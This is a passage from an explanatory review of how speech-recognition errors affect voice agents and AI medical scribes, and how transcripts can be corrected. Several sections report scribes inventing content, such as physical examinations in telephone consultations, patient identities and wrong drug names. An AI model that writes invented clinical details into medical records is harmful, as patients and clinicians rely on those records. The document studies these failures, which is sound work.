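| Kept repeating a failed tool call | 14% | 5% |
| Recovered after mishearing | 42% | 62% |

Fan and colleagues don't report how often the agent misheard callers after training, so the results show that it recovered better from errors, but not whether it heard callers more accurately. The trained agent asked callers to spell names, retried lookups with corrected spellings, and switched to another detail when the first one failed. The reward didn't include any of these tactics. Training and test share a set of tasks, with the same customers and order numbers, so the agent may partly have learned those particular names. The paper also gives no score for an agent trained only on final outcomes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the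 extra reward.

### Cascades and audio-native systems on the same calls

τ-Voice tested no cascades, but EVA, by Bogavelli and colleagues, compared them with audio-native systems. The best system of each kind completed almost the same share of tasks, 73.9% for the audio-native GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 73.6% for the cascade of Scribe and Gemini 3 Flash. The other audio-native systems completed 34.5% to 67.4%, and the other cascades 33.8% to 63.7%. One of the audio-native systems also used Gemini 3 Flash, which received the audio directly and wrote replies for a speech synthesizer. It completed 67.4%, so the language model did no better with the audio than with Scribe's nearly perfect transcripts. The two Gemini systems ran on different calling software, which may account for some of the difference.

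Accents and noise hurt EVA's cascades much more than its audio-native models, but this pattern did not hold in other tests. A French accent caused no significant loss of accuracy in the three EVA models that produce speech themselves, including GPT-Realtime-1.5. In the τ-Voice retail calls, varied accents lowered GPT-Realtime-1.5 from 71% to 60% and xAI's model from 48% to 30%, while Google's barely changed. Billa found the opposite of EVA's result for noise. With background voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while a Whisper cascade lost 2.6. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio may have protected that cascade. How well a system handles accents and noise seems to depend more on the particular model than on whether it writes a transcript.

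Audio-native models have their clearest advantage when speakers correct themselves. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, recorded 12 people making 100 requests with natural hesitations and self-corrections, such as asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. GPT-Realtime handled 59% of the self-corrections properly, four other audio-native systems 29% to 47%, and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o 18%. These percentages are consistent with only 17 recordings, which would mean that GPT-Realtime got ten right and the cascade about three. Similarly, in the Spanish freight calls, GPT-Live kept a corrected price that the two cascades mostly lost. Over all 100 requests, the cascade completed 45%, a higher share than two of the five audio-native systems did.

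Conversations with real people also show no clear winner. For its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the company Artificial Analysis has people talk to unidentified systems to complete tasks such as booking a dental appointment. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, which is audio-native, completed 94.7% of its tasks, ElevenLabs' standard cascade 90.5%, and Inworld's cascade 69.9%. Both cascades use the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 21-point gap between them must come from the recognizer, the synthesizer or the software that connects them.

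### The newest voice models

Voice agents have improved quickly since the first τ-Voice results. The best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models, according to *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company that built the test. Sierra credits the last and largest jump to a voice model that reasons before it acts.

Results on τ-Voice 2.0, the second version of the test, support the same conclusion. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in late November 2026, Phonic 1 led with 79.9%, followed by GPT-Live-1 with 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 with 71.6%. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 30.8% with minimal reasoning and 39.8% with high reasoning. Its hearing presumably didn't change between the two runs, so the nine-point gain came from more reasoning. These scores measure completed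 tasks, not misheard values, and a system can raise them by noticing and correcting a mishearing.

GPT-Live-1 has features of both designs. In this test, its instructions tell it to hand reasoning and tool calls to another model. If it passes on what the caller said as text, a wrong digit in that text does the same harm as a wrong digit in a transcript.

### Finding a misheard word without a transcript

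Bogavelli and colleagues compared cascades' transcripts with what callers said and showed that misheard names and codes limit cascades' performance. They scored transcription accuracy only for cascades, because an audio-native model has no transcript of its own to check. This gives some support to Tay and colleagues' argument that failures inside audio-native models are harder to detect.

When an audio-native agent enters the wrong order number, its developer sees only the tool call. The model may have misheard a digit, or heard it correctly and copied the wrong order number from earlier in the conversation. Ray and colleagues needed two people to review each failed call, and the two agreed on only 84% of the calls before discussing the rest. They also had the simulated caller's script, which nobody has for a real customer.

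A developer can run a separate recognizer on the recording, but its transcript may differ from what the agent acted on. If the recognizer gets an order number right and the agent used a wrong one, the log will look as though the agent heard the caller correctly.

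## How do transcription errors reach medical records?

Transcription errors can reach medical records through AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and verified at least one error in 31% of the notes. Some scribe errors start with a misheard word, but others come from the language model that writes the note, and better speech recognition would not prevent those.

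### From the consultation to the signed note

A microphone records the conversation, and a speech recognizer transcribes it. A language model then picks out what matters clinically and arranges it in a note under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. After that, other clinicians usually treat the note as fact.

A transcription error can be caught at several points before it reaches the medical record. The note-writing model may correct it from context, as the surgeons' voice agent did when it changed "city" back to "CT". The model can also turn the error into a plausible statement. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic that uses a Dutch-language scribe, gives an example involving the heart drug nebivolol, where the draft note read "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"). Presumably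 the recognizer wrote "geen lol" for "nebivolol", and the language model turned that into a statement about the patient.

The clinician has the best chance to catch an error, because they still remember the conversation. After that, the patient may have to catch it. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later found this false claim in a medical letter. A finished letter doesn't show whether the recognizer or the language model introduced the error.

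*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Associated Press report that clinicians had used Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, for more than 7 million visits. The Associated Press also reported that Nabla deleted the recordings for data safety reasons. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but nobody can then check a note against the recording of the visit.

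### Text that nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test by outside researchers of whether OpenAI's Whisper invents text. The researchers used 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from interviews in which 437 people in the United States talked about their lives, described pictures or retold fairy tales. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran every clip through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so a program picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the speech, and people then checked those clips.

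The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 of about 26,300 transcripts (1.2%) contained some. They judged 38% of the 312 harmful: 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated a video presenter or pointed to a website. A few fell into more than one category. In one transcript, an invented claim that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" followed a remark about a viral illness.

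Roughly one transcript in 200 contained harmful invented text. That rate is low for a ten-second clip, but a medical visit lasts much longer. If 1.2% of clips contain invented text, harmful or not, and the errors are independent, about half of all ten-minute recordings would contain some. The true rate is probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

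Koenecke and colleagues suggest that Whisper invents text partly because its decoder tends to fill gaps with likely words. This would explain why it added "Thank you for watching!" to a sentence about Cinderella, since many YouTube videos end that way. The researchers ran the same 187 clips through recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable inventions, so they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, and the other recognizers might have failed on different ones.

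The researchers also blame pauses. The clips of people with aphasia were silent or nearly silent 41% of the time, compared with 15% for the other speakers, and 1.7% of them contained invented text, compared with 1.2%. Pauses seem to explain only part of this gap. In the researchers' statistical model, that much extra silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, but the actual odds were about 42% higher for people with aphasia.

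These figures are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. That spring, 83% of the runs on those clips had done so, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. They attribute it to a November update to Whisper.

The audit by Mei and colleagues appeared in 2026 but describes the same period, because its transcripts date from October 2023. It covers six recognizers and 6,185 recordings of 537 people with and without aphasia. All six had a WER 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. The researchers used several error measures to choose 1,198 suspicious recordings, read the transcripts, and found 56 with invented text, or at least 0.9% of all the recordings. All 56 came from Whisper, and 53 were of people with aphasia. In 35 of them, Whisper had switched to another language. Spot checks of the other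 five systems found no invented text, but this is weaker evidence than a full review.

Mei and colleagues also altered 241 recordings in seven ways and ran them through Whisper in February 2024. Whisper invented text in 7.8% of the transcripts. Loud noise throughout a recording and cutting the recording off early both significantly increased the number of inventions. When a recording was cut off, Whisper tended to predict the next word or two. Ten seconds of silence at the start made no significant difference. Pauses in aphasic speech may therefore lead to invented text more because of the background noise and unfinished sentences that come with them than because of the silence itself.

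### Invented text in newer recognizers

Later studies mostly use recordings that contain no speech, so any text in the transcript is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 this way. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of sounds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested newer recognizers on files of noise.

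| Recognizer | Share of speechless recordings with text | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% | *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* |
| Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Whisper small | 72.6% | Aparin and colleagues |
| FunASR | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

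The same Whisper model scored 40% on one set of sounds and 87% on another, so the rate depends heavily on the test. The lower figures for the other recognizers come from a third set, so they don't show that those recognizers are safer, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. According to the GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models*, Google's Chirp 2 wrote whole paragraphs during the music in news broadcasts, which the older Chirp did not do. Chirp 2 also left out speech, including a pilot's message that the plane had to return to Portland.

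Much of the text Whisper hallucinates is easy to recognize. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) lists repeated acknowledgments, subtitle phrases, applause markers and animal sounds. The note-writing model would probably ignore "thanks for watching", or a clinician would delete it from the note. A repeated "okay" or "yes" is more worrying if it follows a doctor's question, because it could be mistaken for the patient's answer.

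None of these rates measures how often invented text appears in consultation transcripts. Consultations have stretches without speech, while the doctor examines the patient or types, but a product may remove them before the recognizer runs. In Mansoor and colleagues' tests, though, software that removes these stretches made Whisper miss much more whispered speech.

### Drug names and doses

Many drug names are rare words, which recognizers often replace with common ones. In the Dutch clinic, the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", which means plant care. A clinician would notice that at once, but a different drug, or the right drug at the wrong strength, is harder to spot.

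*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a peer-reviewed study, counted errors in an AI scribe's records of simulated medication histories. The scribe, which processed video as well as sound, got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong compared with a human's record. Eight of the errors were wrong drug names, eight were wrong strengths or forms, and two were wrong dosing directions. In one case 145 mg became 160 mg. In another, dutasteride with tamsulosin, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, became solifenacin with tamsulosin, which is also a real combination. The 2% covers all data points, including details such as dates of birth, so it isn't an error rate for drugs alone. Some of the errors may have come from the video rather than the speech.

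Commercial scribes have done worse in less controlled tests. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 scribes after trying them on two conversations between health workers and patients. Twelve of the scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine fabricated information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Two conversations are too few to estimate how often a typical note has the wrong drug.

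The consultant Will Falk, quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that these were scribes from 2024, that better ones have since appeared, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The age of the systems is a fair point, but Fox and colleagues still found errors in notes collected in June and August 2026. The errors were concentrated in medication and allergy information, along with invented patient identities. Also in August, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that scribes had been getting drugs and diagnoses wrong in National Health Service records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). The service uses 27 scribes, and regulators treat none of them as a medical device.

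### Denied symptoms

When a transcript drops the word "no", it can add a symptom to the patient's record. Jiang and colleagues found at least one reversed finding in 19% of Whisper's transcripts of simulated consultations. No peer-reviewed study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted lost negations separately in scribes' notes, but individual cases do occur. In the simulated medication histories, for example, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

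The best evidence on how much such errors matter comes from *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), which a workshop on spoken dialogue systems published in February 2026. The paper uses 298 patient utterances from 42 conversations, all with at least one difference between the recognizer's transcript and the correct one. Half of the conversations were real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, conducted by an AI agent and transcribed by Google's Chirp. The other half were mock consultations with a family doctor, transcribed by Deepgram's Nova-3.

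Two clinicians compared the versions and judged whether the faulty one would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They could answer that it made no difference, that it made a difference with minimal clinical impact, or that the impact was significant. They agreed on 79% of the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

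The two clinicians' ratings had a kappa of 0.54, which means they achieved 54% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Both put most errors in the harmless category, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They mostly disagreed about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one, and they resolved the differences by discussion.

Ellis and colleagues compared 28 automatic measures with the final labels, after dropping 20 cases that differed only in sounds such as "um". The table gives the absolute values of some of the rank correlations (Kendall's tau). A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranked errors perfectly in order of harm, in either direction, and 0 that its ranking was unrelated to harm.

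| Measure | Correlation with clinicians' labels |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (shared four-word sequences) | 0.13 |
| WER | 0.21 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 0.23 |
| Clinical BLEURT (trained on ratings of medical notes) | 0.38 |
| Best measure: whether each version logically implies the other | 0.42 |

Word error rate (WER) is a weak guide to clinical impact, and even the best measure is only a moderate one. In one consultation, a doctor asks a patient who is short of breath about swollen lips and a closing throat, which are signs of a dangerous allergic reaction. The patient can feel something in the lips but says "Not throat". The transcript has "not so", which no longer rules out the throat, yet its WER is only 12%. In another consultation, a patient who denies nausea says "been feeling fine actually", and the transcript has "it's sitting fine actually". Clinicians saw no impact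 from this error, but the WER is 33%. The second transcript scored worse than the first on all 28 measures. Ellis and colleagues picked these examples to make their point, so the correlations are better evidence of how the measures perform in general.

The study can't show how often recognition errors matter in practice because Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added bad ones. The sample's average word error rate was about 50%.

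They also built a replacement for the measures, which uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the two transcripts and judge the clinical impact. On 50 test cases, it matched the final labels 90% of the time, while the two clinicians' original answers matched 94% and 80%. The clinicians had an advantage because they had settled the final labels themselves. Like WER, the method needs a correct transcript, so it can't check a live consultation.

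### Errors that the note-writing model adds

A medical note can contain errors even when the transcript is correct. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports a study at Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences that language models had written from transcripts. The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of these sentences and omissions of content from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. These errors are separate from any speech recognition errors.

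Fox and colleagues found errors that a speech recognizer could hardly have caused. Two of their three scribes wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note described the rash under examination findings. Two scribes also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had taken it back. One of the three scribes received the correct transcript as text, so all of its errors came from the note-writing step. The other two worked from the audio, and the published totals don't separate their recognition errors from their fabrications.

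*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated six scribes' transcripts and notes separately. Two scribes had only good transcripts but excellent notes, and one had the reverse. This is thin evidence, given six products and a coarse scale, but it suggests that small speech recognition errors often don't carry over into the note. All six scribes left something out. The researchers saw no errors in names or numbers.

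Plausible errors can end up in the medical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which a human interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, ten when interpreting patients and ten when interpreting clinicians. One scribe carried 11 mistakes into the note, eight from patients' speech and three from clinicians'. The other carried over 12, ten from patients' speech and two from clinicians'. Fewer of the clinician mistakes got through, probably because the scribes could also use the clinician's original English but depended on the interpreter for the patient's words. A model that writes a note from one faulty transcript likewise has no second version to check it against.

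Few accounts so far show clearly which step causes which error. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* lists the link between recognizer accuracy and errors in notes as a topic for future research.

### How many notes contain an error?

The 31% in Fox and colleagues' audit depends heavily on how strictly they counted errors. A language model proposed 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each of these, with a third model deciding when they disagreed, and 618 remained. The researchers re-reviewed a fifth of the notes, changing only the instruction, and 9.3% of the proposed errors were upheld under the strict version and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of those notes counted as containing an error ranged from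 28% to 97%.

The strict count is more likely too low than too high. Doctors who checked samples without knowing the verdicts agreed with 32 of 33 accepted errors, but also thought all 13 rejected ones were real. However, the scribes had no access to patient records, which hospitals often give them. Excluding invented identities and dates, since a record would have supplied the correct ones, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

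Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite an AI scribe company's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote about the same visits. The company was evaluating its own product, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how often physicians' notes contain such errors.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Vendors and hospitals rely on clinicians to catch errors when they review notes, and the evidence that this works comes mostly from clinicians' own reports. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at one medical group audited random samples of their own notes. They found few invented or omitted details and considered the scribe safe as long as someone checked every note. However, a clinician who missed an error when signing a note may well miss it again in an audit.

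In another company's evaluation, which Fox and colleagues also cite, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The comparison is rough because the company deliberately made the automated reviewer more sensitive, so the gap includes both errors that clinicians missed and ones they didn't think worth counting. None of these studies planted known errors in draft notes and counted how many of them clinicians removed before signing, which would directly test clinician review as a safeguard.

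Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page shows that a symptom is missing. Wrong words that fit the context are also hard. Harrington and colleagues missed several even though they could check the recording, and a busy doctor usually has only memory to check against.

### What the scribes improve

Clinicians have good reasons to accept these risks. The Dutch-language cardiology clinic spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit, and its doctors could look at patients instead of the keyboard. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* also cites a rollout covering more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks, where physicians reported less work after hours. It also cites an American multicenter study in which burnout fell significantly within 30 days. The medical group whose clinicians audited their own notes saw no change in patient satisfaction.

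It's less clear whether the notes themselves are better. *For the record*, a review of the research, finds that AI notes score well for organization and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them. But in the largest comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, 30 raters scored the notes of 11 AI scribes below those of 18 human note-takers on every aspect of quality. That comparison used a version of the rating scale most such studies use, and the scale's reliability is doubtful. When two people rated the same 220 emergency department notes on the original scale, their scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

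## Can transcripts be corrected before anyone uses them?

Software can correct some transcription errors, most reliably when it has a list of the names that might occur. In a test on companies' earnings calls, such a list roughly halved a recognizer's errors on rare names and terms. A language model can also correct a finished transcript without the recording, but in one set of tests it added errors to 4% to 18% of the transcripts that had none.

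*Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) surveys five kinds of methods that improve a recognizer without redesigning it or collecting new transcribed recordings. Fusion combines a separate language model's probabilities with the decoder's during transcription. Rescoring uses a language model to choose among the recognizer's n-best transcripts, and correction writes a new transcript from the recognizer's output. Distillation and training adjustment change how the recognizer learns. The survey rates fusion's robustness "high" and correction's "low-medium", the lowest of the five.

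### Giving the recognizer a list

Contextual biasing supplies a list of likely names, such as a company's staff or a patient's drugs, before the recognizer starts. The simplest form resembles fusion. At each step, the decoder adds a bonus to any token y that starts or continues a listed name:

score(y) = log p(y | sound, text so far) + λ · b(y)

Here b(y) is 1 for such a token and 0 for any other, and λ sets the size of the bonus.

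In the earlier example of the nurse on a poor phone line, the nurse said "Lamictal", but the recognizer judged "Lamisil" almost seven times as likely. If the list contains only Lamictal and the bonus makes it ten times as likely, the recognizer now favors the right drug by three to two. If the nurse really says "Lamisil", the sound favors it by three to one and its frequency by twenty to one. Together these make it sixty times as likely as Lamictal, so the recognizer still gets it right even with the tenfold bonus for Lamictal. A hundredfold bonus would make the recognizer write Lamictal, a drug that nobody mentioned. A hospital's full drug list contains both names, so both get the bonus and the recognizer again mistakes Lamictal for Lamisil.

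Newer systems learn how to use the list. *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) adds two methods for this to Whisper large-v2, and both first turn each list entry into a vector. The lookup method compares these vectors with the decoder's state at every step and passes on the spelling of the best match, unless a special "nothing relevant" vector matches better. The vocabulary method makes each entry a single new token, so the decoder can output a whole name in one step.

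They compared these methods with speech language models, which take the list as text in a prompt. The table shows the error rate on rare words (names, acronyms and special terms) in 637 clips from earnings calls.

| List | Whisper, lookup | Whisper, vocabulary | VibeVoice-ASR, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| Only the rare words spoken in the clip | 11.7% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
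| Those words and 250 others | 11.9% | 11.2% | 16.4% |
| Only the 250 others | 22.0% | 29.0% | 22.6% |

No real system could have the list in the second row, because it would have to know in advance what the speaker will say. The third row is closer to practice, and there the lookup method kept nearly all of its gain while VibeVoice lost about half. The last row resembles a call about someone who isn't on the list. In that row, both Whisper methods did worse than with no list, and the vocabulary method's error rate rose by more than half, mostly because of insertions.

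Very long lists of terms can make the rest of the transcript less accurate. In *LaSR* (2026), a list of 1,000 terms lowered one model's entity error rate from 20.4% to 15.4% and its WER from 6.3% to 5.8%. With 2,000 terms, the entity error rate was 16.2%, still better than with no list, but WER rose to 9.3%. In *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026), WER rose with much shorter lists, from 2.4% with 100 words to 6.0% with 500 on clearly read audiobooks. Training can raise the limit on list length. *RLBR* (2026) rewarded a model for getting listed words right and cut its errors on them by a further 28% to 44%.

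Another option is to shorten the list for each recording. Huber and Waibel had a second model judge whether each listed word occurred in the clip. With 250 extra words on the list, this lowered VibeVoice's error rate from 16.4% to 12.1%. The method is slow because the second model must process the audio once for every word on the list. According to *KeyASRBench* (2026), Apple retrieves only similar-sounding names from a user's personal data and reports 73.6% fewer name errors on a voice assistant task.

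### Names that nobody said

In *Contextual Earnings-22*, Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) gave six speech recognition systems lists of the people, companies and products mentioned in earnings calls. All six recognized names better with a list. They did less well when the list covered the whole hour-long call instead of just the 15-second clip being transcribed, mainly because some systems wrote listed names that nobody had said in the clip.

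In one clip, a speaker says "Good morning Johan". Without a list, a system from the company Argmax wrote "Yoran", which a reader might recognize as a misspelling. With the list, it wrote "Julien", a more plausible error because someone else on the call had that name.

Lists also caused failures that had little to do with names. OpenAI's Whisper service left out the sentence introducing an analyst whose name was on its list, and transcribed another English speaker in Swedish. The open-source version wrote the company name "Sify" more than a dozen times in a row. Durmus and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem and don't report how common such failures are.

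Putting names in a prompt may help little with difficult recordings. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, studied a volunteer's transcription of interviews from Skagway, Alaska, taped in the 1970s and 1980s. The volunteer routinely included the speakers' names, a short biography and 34 local terms in the prompt. After preregistering their hypotheses, the researchers transcribed 19 cassette sides with and without this information. For GPT-4o Transcribe, the median change in WER was 0.6 points for the worse, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.0.

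The prompt slightly lowered the error rate on the listed words, from 23.7% to 22.0%. But those words made up only 4.6% of the text, so overall WER fell by about 0.08 points. In a later rerun, results from the same settings varied by more than the differences between prompts.

A list can change with every call, but training on synthetic speech, as Zhou and colleagues did with street names, helps only with the names in the training data. Training is more useful for numbers, since nobody can list every amount a caller might say, but it still leaves errors. Subedi's model for Nepali payments sometimes put a 5 in front of an amount, turning 800 into 5800, and Subedi concludes that payment apps need a separate confirmation step.

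### Basketball commentary

Ron, Gilboa and Dubnov (2026), in *Enhancing ASR Performance Through LLM-Driven Context Generation*, built a system that makes its own short list for each recording. They tested it on 421 clips of NBA game commentary, mostly about 15 seconds long. By their count, names account for 35% of Whisper's errors on these clips, such as "Christmas Por Zingas" for "Kristaps Porzingis".

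The system transcribes each clip twice. After the first pass, GPT-4o identifies the topic and picks out likely names and basketball terms. Software compares the names with official player rosters by spelling, and a filter drops weak matches. GPT-4o then puts what is left into one sentence, which is Whisper's prompt for the second pass. Whisper reads only the last 224 tokens of a prompt, so the rarest names go near the end.

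| Version | WER | Clips improved | Clips made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 21.7% | – | – |
| Second pass, topic only | 23.8% | 88 | 109 |
| GPT-4o edits the text, no second pass | 21.7% | 81 | 82 |
| Second pass, topic and names | 21.0% | 155 | 87 |
| Second pass, full system | 18.0% | 169 | 30 |

Editing the text without the recording brought no overall gain, because GPT-4o made as many transcripts worse as it improved. In the second pass, Whisper compared the suggested names with the audio. Adding names without the filter still made the transcripts of one clip in five worse, and even the full system inserted names wrongly in 3.2% of cases.

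Ron and colleagues also added a safeguard, because prompts sometimes made Whisper cut sentences short. The system keeps the first transcript if the second is less than 80% as long, which happened in nearly 10% of clips. They don't make clear whether the simpler versions had this safeguard. If not, some of the full system's advantage comes from discarding bad results rather than from better prompts.

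The task suits the method unusually well because the league publishes complete rosters and commentators rarely name anyone who isn't on them. The recognizer was Whisper Medium, and a stronger one might make fewer errors for the system to correct. The system adds about 3.3 seconds per clip, which is acceptable for captions but awkward in a phone call.

### Repairing text without the sound

A language model that receives only the transcript can fix "picker roll", because the words make little sense and a common phrase sounds almost the same. It can't do this for a name it has never encountered. It might flag "Inneke Dollhouse" as an error, but nothing in the text indicates that the surname should be "Daalhuis". Numbers are even harder to correct, because a sentence like "Do not give more than fifty milligrams" reads just as well with "fifteen". Even if the model flagged the number, it could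 only choose the more usual one.

The model can also change text that was right. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* that language models given a simple instruction to correct a transcript often made more errors than they fixed. One model received the line "where is the nist hotel" and replied that it couldn't answer the question. Others continued the story in the transcript, corrected the speaker's grammar or returned nothing.

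Fang and colleagues got better results by having the model first decide whether a sentence contained an error. If it did, the model found the misrecognized word, considered its pronunciation, listed similar-sounding words and chose one. A last step rejected answers that didn't follow this procedure. With GPT-4o, the method lowered the word error rate of an already accurate recognizer from 3.35% to 3.19% on clean English audiobooks and from 8.77% to 8.38% on noisier ones.

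Average error rates hide much of the damage, as Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) show in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*. They split the change in WER into parts:

fall in WER = (R − D + I) / N

R is the number of wrong words that the corrector fixes, D the number of right words it spoils, I the net number of extra words it removes, and N the length of the reference. A corrector that fixes 20 words and spoils 20 others leaves WER unchanged.

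Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to correct its own first-draft transcripts and those from a separate recognizer, with and without the audio. The table shows how many of the perfect transcripts it added at least one error to.

| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recognizer's transcript, text only | Recognizer's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, synthetic voice | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
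| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

On the medical dictation, text-only correction of the recognizer's output left WER almost unchanged at about 16% and introduced errors into about one in seven perfect transcripts. Some of the changes were harmless differences in spelling, but others were serious. Without the audio, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" and turned "oxyconosol", a misspelling of the antifungal oxiconazole, into "oxycontin", an opioid. With the audio, it got both right and also corrected "see you soon" to "seizure".

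The difference can't be attributed entirely to the audio, because the instructions also differed. But the text-only instructions were stricter, so they probably don't explain the extra damage. Even with the recording, GPT Audio, an OpenAI model, introduced errors into 21% and 31% of the perfect transcripts in two of the three collections.

Rewriting transcripts for readability carries a similar risk. In *AI_LectureNote*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that turns transcripts of Korean medical lectures into study notes. They checked 101 sentences containing a term that gives a direction, such as "hypo-" or "hyper-". The number with that term wrong or missing rose from 7 to 11 after rewriting one recognizer's output, and from 11 to 13 after rewriting another's. The increase could be chance, because the sentences came from only four lectures and one person labeled them. Shin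 and Kim's rewriting also made transcripts cleaner but lowered the accuracy of answers to questions about Korean conferences.

### Weak and strong recognizers

Correction helps most when the language model can supply something the recognizer lacks. In *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to correct transcripts of children talking with clinicians, using each recognizer's five best guesses. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) used five guesses in the same way for West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers.

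The Frisian study also addresses a common doubt about such results, that a language model may be reproducing test sentences from its training data. To check this, Hao and colleagues recorded four men reading sentences from a storybook that isn't available online, along with 100 newly written ones, and compared the results with those on a public test set.

| Speech and recognizer | Corrector | WER before | WER after |
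|---|---|---|---|
| Children and clinicians, Whisper Large V3 as released | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Children and clinicians, WavLM trained on such speech | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 50.6% |
| Children and clinicians, Whisper turbo trained on such speech | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| Frisian, public sentences, XLS-R | GPT-5.1 | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| Frisian, unpublished sentences, XLS-R | GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 13.8% |
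| Frisian, unpublished sentences, XLS-R | Qwen3 8B | 21.1% | 20.8% |

GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors on both sets of Frisian sentences, including the unpublished set, so memory of the test text can't explain the gain. It also did better than always choosing the best of the recognizer's five guesses, which would have given a WER of 18.0% on the unpublished sentences. Qwen3 improved only slightly on those sentences, which suggests that the corrector must know the language well.

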